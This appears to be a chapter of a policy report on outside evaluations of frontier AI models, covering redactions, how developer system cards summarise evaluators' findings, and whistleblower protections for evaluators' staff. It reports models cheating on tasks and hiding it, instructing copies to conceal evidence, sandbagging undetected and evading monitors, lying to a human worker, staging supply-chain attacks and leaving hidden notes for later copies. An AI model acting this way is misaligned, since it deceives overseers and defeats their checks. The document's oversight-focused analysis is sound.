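METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applied four criteria. METR looked at the nature and extent of the redactions, whether it agreed with the stated reasons, whether the cuts balanced Anthropic's legitimate interests against the public's interest in transparency, and whether they were material to any of METR's disagreements with the report. There were five redactions, each with a footnote in the public version:

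| Redactions | Anthropic's label | METR's view of the label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Intellectual property protection | Appropriate |
| 1 | Intellectual property protection | The passage contains no intellectual property, but "commercially sensitive" describes it accurately |
| 1 | Public safety reasons | "Public safety and operational security reasons" would be more appropriate |

METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic and would do little to improve the public's understanding of the risk, but it thought Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little downside. The redacted material hadn't greatly influenced METR's conclusions, and METR tried to mark where non-public evidence had informed its opinions.

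Readers learn more from this than from the three kinds of material listed in the GPT-5 case. They know how many cuts were made, where, and for what stated reasons, and they have the opinion of someone outside Anthropic who read the removed text. The corrections to the labels show that METR compared each label with its passage. METR's correction of one label from intellectual property to commercial sensitivity also matters for contracts, because a clause that permits only trade secret redactions might not cover that passage.

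METR's check did not cover whether Anthropic's private answers to more than two dozen questions belonged in the public report. Some of those answers led METR to withdraw a criticism or treat it as less serious. METR labelled withdrawn criticisms "Issue resolved by private correspondence", so readers can at least see where an unpublished answer changed METR's view.

Anthropic then reviewed METR's review, the same kind of check that OpenAI carried out on GPT-5. METR rephrased one minor criticism to reveal less about how scale and training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It disclosed the change as a redaction and told readers that no major conclusion relied on the missing detail. Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review. METR wrote that it wanted to limit the developer to redactions in future reviews, and its November note mentions only a right to redact.

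### California's rule for developers' documents

Anthropic invited METR to judge its redactions, but California now regulates redactions even when a developer has not invited outside review. The state's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

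California's *SB 53* (2025) allows a developer to redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the character of the redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

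The list doesn't include embarrassment or commercial sensitivity, so a developer that wanted to remove a passage like the mislabelled one in the Opus 4.6 report would have to show that it was a trade secret or fell under another ground. Under the five-year rule, an investigator could later compare the public text with the original. But the redaction rule doesn't require anyone outside the company to make that comparison before publication, as METR did, or to say whether the cuts are material.

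The rule covers documents that developers publish to comply with the law, but not an evaluator's own report, so the evaluator still has to get similar protection from its contract. It can reasonably ask for this, because a developer that already has to describe and justify cuts to its own documents can use the same procedure for the evaluator's report.

### What evaluators withhold by choice

Evaluators also remove some material without a developer asking them to. ISED's guidance lists datasets with safety-critical content, adversarial techniques that would help malicious users, and test questions that could end up in a model's training data. For a dangerous dataset, it recommends explaining how the evaluator created and validated the questions, describing their general properties, and perhaps adding synthetic examples. Readers can then judge whether the test was sensible without seeing the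 dangerous material.

The guidance also distinguishes between audiences. The public might learn that an attack defeated a model's safeguards, while a government institute receives the method under suitable controls and the developer receives enough detail to fix the flaw. An evaluator that plans for this before testing can write the public version first and put the dangerous details in an annex. This is easier than cutting them out of a finished report, where the evaluator may remove a detail from the results section but miss it in the methods section.

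Test questions need protection for a different reason, since developers could train on them. ISED recommends holding back part of every dataset, and warns that a small reserve may not be enough because developers can generate new training questions from the published ones. SecureBio keeps some tasks private and regularly compares models' scores on those with their scores on the rest. It reports overall statistics so developers can't identify and train for particular tasks. It also adds canary strings, unique sequences of characters that help people detect whether a document has leaked or entered training data. METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports also end with canary strings.

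An evaluator's own omissions can weaken a report as much as a developer's redactions do. A reader who sees only an overall score can't tell whether the model failed the easy questions or the dangerous ones. The evaluator also has an interest in secrecy, which can hide badly written questions. It should label its own omissions separately from the developer's and include them in its materiality statement. Where possible, an outside specialist should check the withheld questions. Otherwise readers may blame the developer for every gap, or assume that every gap is there to protect the public.

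### How reviews go wrong

Delay past the model's release is the easiest failure to cause and to excuse, but a long review proves little by itself. METR's review of the pilot sabotage report ran from 20 August to 28 October 2025 because both organisations revised their documents several times. The dates when the evaluator sent its finished draft and when the developer answered are more informative. These steps are visible for the Opus 4.6 review, which METR submitted on 4 March 2026 and published on 12 March. If a report gives only its publication date, outsiders can't tell whether the evaluation or the developer's legal review caused the delay.

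Softened wording is harder to detect than removed text, though it can change a reader's estimate of the risk. Possible signs are a vague adjective where the rest of the report gives numbers, or a summary that is less alarming than the findings. Neither proves that the developer interfered, since evaluators may choose cautious wording themselves. Earlier versions are better evidence. METR's criticisms of the pilot report fell from 17 minor and six significant in an earlier version to nine minor and three significant in the published one. METR explained that Anthropic had addressed many of its points and that some of the remaining criticisms were new, but readers had only the totals.

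For Opus 4.6, METR (2026) went further and published two reviews, one of the report as it first received it and one of the report after Anthropic had revised it. It recommended the earlier review to readers. The later one dropped two significant and six minor criticisms, which an appendix lists, so readers can check whether each was dropped because Anthropic fixed the problem. Publishing both reviews doesn't reveal changes made before the earlier one was final, but it makes it much harder to quietly soften criticisms between the two.

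Readers can sometimes detect an unmarked cut because a test described in the methods section is missing from the results, or because a confident conclusion has no evidence near it. But a report can also read smoothly after a cut, so readers need a statement that the evaluator has marked every removal. In the pilot review, METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked all its redactions where they occurred, which gave readers some assurance that the rest of the text was intact.

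A report can lack context even when nothing in it has been redacted. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, and stated that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question. METR learned this from Anthropic in private and expected the company to correct the report. Anthropic had left the fact out rather than redacting it, so no mark showed readers that something was missing. Signs of such omissions are a percentage without the number of people or attempts behind it, a result without the model version, and a word such as "none" with no account of who was asked and what they answered.

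## Comparing the evaluator's report with the developer's summary

Unmarked omissions are easiest to find when the evaluator and the developer both write about the same tests. The evaluator may publish a long report, which the developer usually summarizes in a paragraph or two of the system card. Many readers see only the card, because it comes out with the model and covers everything else about it too. Anyone who has to rely on an outside finding should read the two accounts side by side.

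### How to compare them

A reader can compare the two documents by splitting the evaluator's report into single claims, each about one version of the model under one set of conditions, and looking for each claim in the developer's summary. "The model can't fully automate AI research" and "the model falls below our threshold for concern" sound alike, but the evaluator may have made only the first claim. The reader can then trace every sentence that the developer attributes to the evaluator back to the report, because the developer's own explanation can end up in the middle of the summary, where readers will take it for the evaluator's finding.

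The comparison of each matched claim starts with the numbers, including the older model's score, since the size of an improvement depends on it. Next comes the uncertainty: the interval, the number of attempts, and any statement that the evaluator doesn't trust its own figure. The last step is to check which version the evaluator tested, whether the safeguards were on, and how long the evaluator had. SecureBio, for example, had two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 only from 2 to 9 April 2026, and its three experts spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with them. If a summary reports that experts did not get a dangerous answer out of a model, that result means less after 22 hours of trying than after six months.

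Caveats and recommendations come next. Tone is best compared last, because a calm summary is not a fault if the evaluator's report is also calm.

An omission from the developer's summary matters if restoring the missing sentence would change what a reader thinks of the model's abilities, its behaviour or the strength of the evidence. Hardly anyone would change their view on learning the name of the testing software, but many would on learning that a human had helped the model. Omissions can also make a model look more dangerous than the evaluator found it, so it is a mistake to look only for those that flatter the developer.

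### GPT-5.6 Sol, claim by claim

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card covers METR's evaluation of Sol in one paragraph, labeled as OpenAI's own summary, and links to METR's report. OpenAI's card for Sol's limited preview has the same paragraph and link.

| Point | METR's report | OpenAI's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | About 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 if METR discards those attempts, over 270 if cheating counts as success | No figures |
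| Uncertainty | 5 to 40 hours for the first estimate, 13 to 11,400 for the second; none of the three is robust | The result depends heavily on how METR treats cheating, and METR does not consider it robust |
| Amount of cheating | More than any public model METR had run in the same setup | "Unusually high" |
| Cause of cheating | The model's own tendencies, and possibly the wording of prompts and tasks | OpenAI's belief that better instruction following and training for persistence may explain it |
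| Access | Final and "railfree" versions, raw reasoning, a setup guide, answers to a questionnaire | Not described |
| Time allowed | Not stated | Not stated |
| Ability to do AI research | Would not fully automate it; does not reach OpenAI's "Critical" level | Would not fully automate it |
| Other misbehaviour | Concealing what it had done | Not mentioned in this paragraph |
| Later models | Much less visible misbehaviour could be a reason for more concern | Left out |
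| Advice on release | None | None |

OpenAI's decision to print none of the three estimates is easy to defend, since printing only one would have misled readers. But "not robust" could describe a figure that is off by 10%, and here the highest estimate was more than twenty times the lowest. Adding a sentence with the range would have shown readers how inconclusive the test was.

OpenAI had asked for this in the playbook for outside evaluations that it published six weeks before the card. It praised METR's work on an earlier model, GPT-5.4, whose time horizon fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 when human reviewers excluded the successes that depended on cheating. OpenAI wrote that an estimate is much more useful when readers can see "how much the result depends on that judgment". In the Sol card, OpenAI said that the result depended on the judgement but did not say how much.

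The sentence about persistence has a different problem. It appears in a paragraph that OpenAI presents as a summary of METR's report, but METR made no such finding. OpenAI does introduce it with "We believe", so a careful reader can tell whose view it is. The explanation may be right, and OpenAI says that its internal experiments support it. But according to the same card, Sol attempted to cheat in 12 per cent of samples in cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compared with 15 per cent for GPT-5.5. If greater persistence were the whole explanation, one would expect Sol to cheat more there too. METR's remark that prompts and task wording affect the rate of cheating fits both results better.

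METR's conclusion about AI research is also narrower than it looks in the card. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical, and the company concluded that Sol was below High for self-improvement. METR ruled out only Critical. The METR paragraph closes the section in which OpenAI argues that Sol is below High, so a hurried reader could easily think that METR had confirmed this, though OpenAI never claims that it did.

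It is worth searching the whole card before calling something an omission, because the developer may have reported it elsewhere. OpenAI's paragraph on METR mentions cheating but not concealment. But a few pages later, OpenAI reports AISI's finding that Sol often played down or failed to disclose its cheating in messages to the user, while describing it as cheating in its private reasoning.

The summary's most serious omission is METR's warning about later models. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed Sol's misbehaviour, but warned that a model with a much cleaner record might be better behaved or might have learned to avoid detection. METR thought the second possibility especially plausible because OpenAI had told it of incidents in which Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence. It added that ordinary testing before release could not settle which explanation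 was true, because that would take deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

In the system card for its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI called Astra better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a shorter safety overview, OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI published both findings, but someone who knew METR's Sol evaluation only from the card would not know that METR had already explained why they should be considered together.

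Nothing here suggests that OpenAI picked out the flattering parts. It also left out METR's praise for its monitoring and for its policy of not training against the model's written reasoning. It kept a similar caveat from Apollo Research, which found that Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI told readers that the lower rate could mean Sol was less aware of being tested, or only that its awareness was harder to see. The summary is accurate on the main question, whether Sol could automate AI research, but it poorly conveys how strong METR's evidence was and what METR expected to go wrong next.

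### Omissions that make a model look more dangerous

The best-known story about an outside evaluation comes from the GPT-4 system card of March 2023. Testers from the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, gave GPT-4 a task that involved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated visitors. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not admit this and replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker then solved the puzzle.

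OpenAI described the exchange accurately but left out how much a researcher had contributed, which the Alignment Research Center's own account showed within days. The researcher had pointed GPT-4 towards TaskRabbit and, because the model couldn't operate a web browser, carried out its actions on the site. GPT-4 came up with the lie itself, but not the idea of hiring someone there. News coverage often implied that the model had acted unaided. OpenAI did report in the same card that the testers had found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources, but the anecdote was more memorable. One clause about the researcher would have changed what most readers concluded, so the omission fails the test even though nobody gained from it.

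OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's work on Sol has a milder omission. DNA synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous sequences, and in one of SecureBio's tasks, a model must design fragments that get past this screening. OpenAI reported that the railfree version, which has no learned tendency to refuse, set a new high score and reliably found a known but inconvenient method. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* adds that the version meant for launch refused the task outright. Someone who read only OpenAI's summary would know what the underlying model could do, but might wrongly think customers could get the same help.

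The same pattern appears in ReproBAIT, which tests whether a model can rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. OpenAI reported 85 per cent for the railfree version of Sol and 82 per cent for GPT-5.5. SecureBio's post gives the launch version of Sol 82 per cent, no improvement on its predecessor. OpenAI is unlikely to have invented an improvement in dangerous abilities to make itself look good. It most likely reported the strongest configuration to save space.

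### Omissions that make a model look safer

After Sol's limited release, SecureBio ran BioTIER, a set of prompts that tests whether a model refuses dangerous biology questions and answers harmless ones. Sol responded correctly to 99 per cent of the safe prompts but refused only 66 per cent of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90 per cent. OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's evaluation does not include this result, and the card opens by calling the launch safeguards "our most robust yet".

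The developer may have had innocent reasons for the omission. The summary belongs to a section on capabilities, not safeguards. SecureBio could begin this test only after 26 June, and the card is dated 9 July, so the result may have come too late. The safeguards in the limited release may also have differed from those the public got later. Whatever the reason, the omission changes the summary's meaning, because an official deciding whether Sol's protections were adequate would want to know that an outside test had found a third of the high-risk prompts getting through.

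An accurate refusal rate can still mislead readers. SecureBio's GPT-5.5 report describes a task that asks for a complete plan for a protein design project with possible harmful uses. The model stated a refusal in every run, but in many runs it then searched the web and proposed an "alternative" workflow that met many of the criteria for the original request. A developer could truthfully write that the model refused every time, and readers would wrongly conclude that it had not helped. SecureBio also noted that it had not systematically tested whether a determined user could get around the refusals, a caveat that a shorter summary could easily omit.

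### Baselines that change between reports

Readers can draw the wrong conclusion from figures that both parties copied correctly. The security company Irregular tests models on FrontierCyber, where they must find and exploit unknown flaws in software and hardware now on sale. According to OpenAI's preview card, Sol succeeded on 5 per cent of the "Hard" challenges. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Sol succeeded on 17 per cent of Hard challenges and Astra on 39 per cent. A journalist who took Sol's score from the card and Astra's from Irregular would report a nearly eightfold increase, but Irregular's comparison shows little more than a doubling.

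Irregular may have changed the challenges, the number of attempts or the software around the model between the two reports. OpenAI noted in the preview card that the number of challenges varied between models because some devices were not always available. Whatever the cause, readers comparing two scores should take both from the same report.

SecureBio's figures need the same care. On World-Class Bio, a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, OpenAI's summary gives Sol 68.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 59.7, a gain of about nine points, and SecureBio's own post reports the same scores. But in April SecureBio had scored a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 at 53.2 per cent, which would make the gain about fifteen points. The April score is not wrong, but it is for a version that may not be the one OpenAI released.

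Some differences don't affect the conclusion. The Sol card reports a score of 55.5 per cent on SecureBio's virology questions when OpenAI ran 350 of them, and 53.5 per cent in SecureBio's own evaluation. Both scores are well above the human experts' average of 22.1 per cent.

### Tests with the safeguards switched off

On 1 December 2026 AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, a report on how three OpenAI models performed on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network so far. AISI reports that both Astra models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra was run 12 times, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

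AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards for this test, so the result doesn't describe what the public versions will do. No defenders were fighting back, and an error in the setup gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. A summary that left out any of these facts would exaggerate the danger. But AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also reports that security specialists had reviewed the network's design and that nobody had planted a way in. Leaving that out would understate the achievement, because earlier test networks contained a planted route, which is much easier to find.

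OpenAI's account of Astra mostly describes the safeguards that protect the public, namely a refusal boundary that becomes stricter for users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk, and monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever the deployed model uses tools. AISI measured what the model can do without such protections. The two accounts are compatible, and a reader needs both because safeguards matter more as the model's ability grows. The two organisations agree on how severe that ability is, and AISI considered that its results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical for cybersecurity.

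In the July card, OpenAI wrote that Sol could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. The December report provides good evidence that OpenAI was right. Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, whose network had not been announced, and may not yet have existed, when OpenAI published its claim.

Other pairs of statements only seem to conflict. In September AISI found that Astra carried out software supply-chain attacks in 29.2 per cent of simulations, inventing identities and slipping malicious code into imitation open-source projects (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). OpenAI based its claim that Astra respects boundaries better than Sol partly on a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. A model can behave well in nearly all ordinary work but badly in scenarios designed to elicit bad behaviour.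 A reader would need to know what AISI had told the model to do, which safeguards were on, and how Sol behaved in the same scenarios before treating the percentage as a contradiction.

### A developer that printed the bad news

System cards can also contain findings that a developer has a commercial reason to leave out. Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it, either internally or publicly, because it schemed and deceived so often in situations where deception would serve its goals. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card in May 2025, along with examples of the behaviour, including attempts to write self-spreading computer worms and to leave hidden notes for later copies of the model.

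Anthropic added that Apollo thought the attempts would probably not have worked in practice. Anthropic also said that the early version was too willing to follow harmful instructions because of a fault that the company had since largely fixed. A summary without these points would have given an unfair picture of the model that Anthropic released. But Apollo's advice and evidence concerned the early version, so readers of the card depended mainly on Anthropic for the claim that the final version was better.

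The card therefore summarised an unwelcome finding well. It reported the recommendation without softening it, named the version it applied to, and kept the evaluator's judgement separate from the developer's reply. The paragraph on METR in the Sol card would have been clearer if OpenAI had also kept its explanation of the cheating separate from METR's judgement.

### What developers have to report

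Developers have written these summaries largely as they pleased. STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, sets out what a developer's model report should say about tests of dangerous abilities, starting with chemistry and biology. The report should explain which threat a test relates to, how its designers built and scored it, and how the testers drew out the model's best performance. It should also give the results with their uncertainty, compare them with a human or other baseline, and explain what the developer concluded from them. The standard is voluntary and comes with a template for developers. Outsiders can use the standard to judge whether a report is detailed enough.

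The same questions are useful for checking a summary of somebody else's test. OpenAI's section on SecureBio names the versions, mentions that the biological filters were off, and gives exact scores and some comparisons with GPT-5.5. It does not give the number of runs, the margins of error or the human scores, all of which would fit in three lines. The human scores are missing even though SecureBio found that Sol had beaten every human expert on all four of its knowledge tests.

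California's SB 53 is binding but requires much less. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. The law does not expressly require the developer to name the evaluators, describe their access, report where they disagreed or link to what they published. A developer could probably comply by stating that two outside organisations had tested the model for biological and cyber risks, and readers would learn almost nothing about what those organisations found.

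Another part of SB 53 may do more to keep summaries honest. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If an evaluator warned that a model could help build a biological weapon and the developer wrote that outside testers had raised no concerns, the developer would clearly struggle to defend that statement. A missing caveat is much harder to challenge, because almost any summary leaves some out and the developer can claim it acted in good faith.

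### Why evaluators publish at the same time

Because the rules leave so much to the developer, some evaluators want to publish their own account. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes an independent report or a shorter statement alongside the company's "to avoid our findings being taken out of context". It also corrects its reports if it finds an error or changes its mind, which it could not do with a paragraph in a developer's system card.

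Journalists, customers and officials pay most attention to a model in the days around its launch. If the evaluator's report comes out a month later, news stories will already have used the developer's version, and a correction will reach fewer people. METR dated its Sol report 26 June, the day the limited release began, so anyone who followed the link in the preview card could immediately compare the report with the developer's summary. A developer that knows readers can make this comparison also has a reason to write its summary more carefully.

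Simultaneous publication may force an evaluator to stop testing early so that it can finish by launch day. SecureBio would not have its BioTIER result for Sol if it had stopped work when the model came out. An evaluator can avoid this problem by publishing its main findings and conditions of access on launch day, and the full report when it is ready.

The evaluator can also ask for a contract that requires the developer to send it the summary a few days before publication, correct factual mistakes, mark which explanations are the developer's own, and link to the evaluator's report. Developers already expect to check an evaluator's draft for accuracy, so they can hardly object in principle to the same check on their own summaries. If the two disagree about the wording, the evaluator can quote the disputed sentence in its report and explain what is wrong with it.

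## Speaking out when the contract says no: whistleblower law and escalation

An evaluator can correct a developer's summary only if its contract lets it publish. If the developer withholds permission and people may be in danger, the evaluator's staff may have to rely on whistleblower laws, which forbid punishing people for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing. Most of these laws protect employees from their own employer, so many of the protections are poorly suited to an evaluator's staff, who would be reporting a different organisation.

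Suppose Ruth works in California for a nonprofit that tests AI models. The nonprofit has signed an NDA with a developer but takes no money from the developer. A week before a launch, Ruth finds an easy way to bypass the new model's safeguards and get expert-level help with making a biological weapon. The developer refuses permission to publish the finding and tells the public that outside testers found its safeguards sound. Ruth's director, who fears losing access to future models, tells her to drop the matter.

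If Ruth speaks out, the nonprofit could dismiss her, and the developer could sue over the NDA or stop giving the nonprofit models to test. Whether a law helps her depends on whom it protects, what they may report and to whom, and which of these punishments it forbids.

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects "covered employees" who report that a developer has violated the act or that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The developer may not retaliate or enter into a contract that prevents the report.

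Ruth's finding could qualify on both grounds. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The act lists expert-level help with a biological weapon as one of the causes. The developer's reassuring statement may also break the act's ban on materially false statements about such risks.

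Ruth may be a covered employee. The act defines one as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and deaths caused by a model that has escaped control. The definition doesn't specify an employer. If it covers employees of any organization, it covers Ruth, whose job is to assess such risks, and the developer couldn't use its NDA to keep her from going to the attorney general.

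The rest of the chapter suggests a narrower meaning. Developers must tell covered employees about these rights, either by posting notices in their own workplaces or by writing to each employee at least once a year. A court can order a developer to stop retaliating, but the order can't prevent it from "disciplining or terminating" the person for unrelated conduct, which implies that the developer employs them. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research organisation, concludes that the law protects neither evaluation providers nor contractors from retaliation, though someone who works full-time for one company on long contracts might persuade a court that they are really an employee. Ruth would be unwise to rely on the wider reading until a court has accepted it.

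She would give up substantial legal protections. A covered employee who sues need only show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. The employee can also ask for an immediate court order and recover legal fees. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which LawAI doubts would deter a company with revenue above $500 million.

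Even the developer's own staff may lose protection when they talk to an evaluator. An employee might tell Ruth in an interview about a danger they have never raised with management, but SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to outside evaluators. Embedded assessments depend on such conversations, so the contract should bar the developer from punishing staff for answering an assessor's questions.

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, gives Ruth more help. It bars employers from retaliating against any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency, and a state appeal court held in *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco* (2013) that the violation need not be the employer's own. The nonprofit therefore couldn't lawfully dismiss Ruth for telling the attorney general about the developer's false statement, as long as she had reasonable cause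 to believe that the statement broke the law. But the section restrains only her employer, so it wouldn't stop the developer from suing the nonprofit or refusing to work with it again.

### New York and Illinois

New York's law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and won't protect Ruth. An earlier version protected contractors and subcontractors as well as employees, but legislators removed the whole section. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes the removal to the amendments the governor signed in March 2026, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* places it in an earlier revision of the bill. Both report that the final law has no such section.

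The March amendments also removed a ban on releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Under that ban, Ruth could have reported the planned launch as a violation. The final act allows a developer that follows the disclosure and reporting rules to release a dangerous model.

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, is broader than California's. It covers contractors and, as LawAI points out, protects reports of dangers to public health and safety even when no law has been broken. It would suit a specialist hired directly by the developer. However, it protects reports about the practices of the whistleblower's employer, and Ruth's employer is the nonprofit.

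Illinois passed its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Section 20 uses almost the same definition of "covered employee" as California, so it leaves the same doubt about Ruth. Legislators had a clearer model in another bill before the Illinois General Assembly, which defined "employee" to include contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisors who assess the risk of critical harm.

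The Illinois act also adds a sentence to the state's general Whistleblower Act that may help Ruth more. It forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee for disclosing, in good faith, "any violation" of the AI act. The older clauses mostly protect reports about the employer's own practices and specify who may receive them, but the new sentence has neither limit. Read literally, it would stop the nonprofit from dismissing Ruth for reporting the developer, perhaps even to a newspaper. No court has interpreted the sentence yet, and a judge might apply the older limits to it.

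Ruth would also need a connection to Illinois. The Whistleblower Act applies to organisations with at least one employee in the state, under the definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 174/5*. It has excluded independent contractors since 2025, according to Foley & Lardner's *Illinois Broadens Scope of Whistleblower Act*, so the new sentence would not cover a freelance tester working for the nonprofit.

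Illinois will soon have many more people in Ruth's position. From 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the act, the first such requirement in the United States, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors will see unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict their notes and bind them to confidentiality. The developer then publishes a redacted version of the auditor's report, and the attorney general has no right to the unredacted one. The act gives auditors no express right to report a hidden danger to the state.

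Congress could override all three states' AI laws, and Cooley reported in March 2026 that the White House was urging it to. SB 53 provides that it won't apply where federal law pre-empts it.

### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 fits Ruth's situation much better. It protects people who learn through their work that someone has breached certain EU laws, whether they are employees, self-employed, or staff of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that act and has applied since 2 August 2026.

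The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a developer that launched Ruth's model without fixing the safeguards could well be in breach. The act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the developer might argue that, a week before launch, it had not yet broken the law. But the directive also protects reports of breaches that are very likely to occur.

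Ruth wouldn't be liable for breaking the NDA if she had reasonable grounds to believe that her report was necessary to reveal the breach. This holds even if the report contained trade secrets, and no contract can waive the protection. The directive defines retaliation broadly, to include blacklisting, the early cancellation of a contract for services, and punishment of the organisation that the whistleblower works for. If Ruth showed that she had made a report and then suffered harm, the other side would have to prove that it acted for a different reason.

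Geography is the main obstacle. Each EU country puts the directive into its own law, and Ruth would need a claim that a court in one of those countries would hear. An American nonprofit that tests an American company's model in California may not have one. An evaluator with staff in Paris or Berlin is in a stronger position, and could consider this when deciding who works on an engagement.

### Trade secrets and securities

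Two US federal rules protect certain reports no matter who employs the person making them. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives individuals immunity from trade secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity matters because an NDA may protect trade secrets for decades. It also lets Ruth safely show a lawyer the evidence of the false statement before she decides whether to report it.

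The immunity covers only claims under trade secret law, so the developer might still sue for breach of contract, and it doesn't protect Ruth from dismissal. The act requires employers to mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with their employees and individual contractors. But an NDA between two organisations may not mention it, and Ruth could easily never learn that she has it.

Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) bars anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing an NDA or threatening to. The rule binds the developer even though Ruth isn't its employee, and it applies to private companies as well as listed ones. But it covers only securities violations, so Ruth would need reason to think that the developer had misled investors, for example by telling them while raising money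 that its model had passed outside safety tests. The rule wouldn't cover a danger that the developer had concealed only from the public.

### The proposed federal law

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide. They could report any violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. No contract could waive these rights. Someone who lost their job for reporting could win it back, along with double the lost pay.

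Ruth's protection depends on the bill's definition of an employer, which is whoever pays a person for their work. The nonprofit pays Ruth, so it couldn't dismiss her for reporting the developer, but the developer could still shut her out because it doesn't pay her. The bill forbids employers to "blacklist" a whistleblower, but that wouldn't bind the developer, which was never her employer.

Six senators from both parties introduced the bill on 15 May 2025. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups have since written in support of it and argues that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive NDAs discourages people from going to the government. PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities* still listed the bill as in committee in July 2026. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027,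 its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Three gaps

A model can be dangerous even if its developer breaks no law. Suppose the developer says nothing about outside testing, publishes every document that California requires, and admits in general terms that its safeguards have limits. The model is just as dangerous as before, but Ruth may have no violation to report, and section 1102.5, the trade secret immunity and the SEC rule all depend on one. SB 53 protects reports of danger even when there is no violation, but only if a covered employee makes them and the danger meets a high threshold. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not meet it. The act also excludes a danger that would kill hundreds of people in separate incidents, and a cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out.

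Developers can also retaliate without dismissing anyone. A developer can ignore a nonprofit evaluator's next email and give its next model to a different evaluator. This is a serious threat to an organisation like METR, most of whose published evaluations came from partnerships with developers. Such retaliation is also very hard to prove, because nobody has a right to early access and the developer can always cite cost, security or a shortage of staff. Only the EU directive is broad enough to treat a refusal of access as retaliation, and even then the developer would win if it could show another reason for refusing.

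The American laws also protect individuals but leave their organisations at legal risk. If Ruth reports the danger, the developer may sue the nonprofit because one of its staff broke the NDA. If the nonprofit's board makes the report itself, it has even less protection, because the trade secret immunity and the SEC rule apply to individuals. The EU directive protects an organisation whose employee has spoken out, but it doesn't treat the organisation itself as a whistleblower. The nonprofit therefore has a legal reason to stay silent and let Ruth take the risk, although the board has more authority than she does and could present the evidence better.

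### Telling an authority or telling the press

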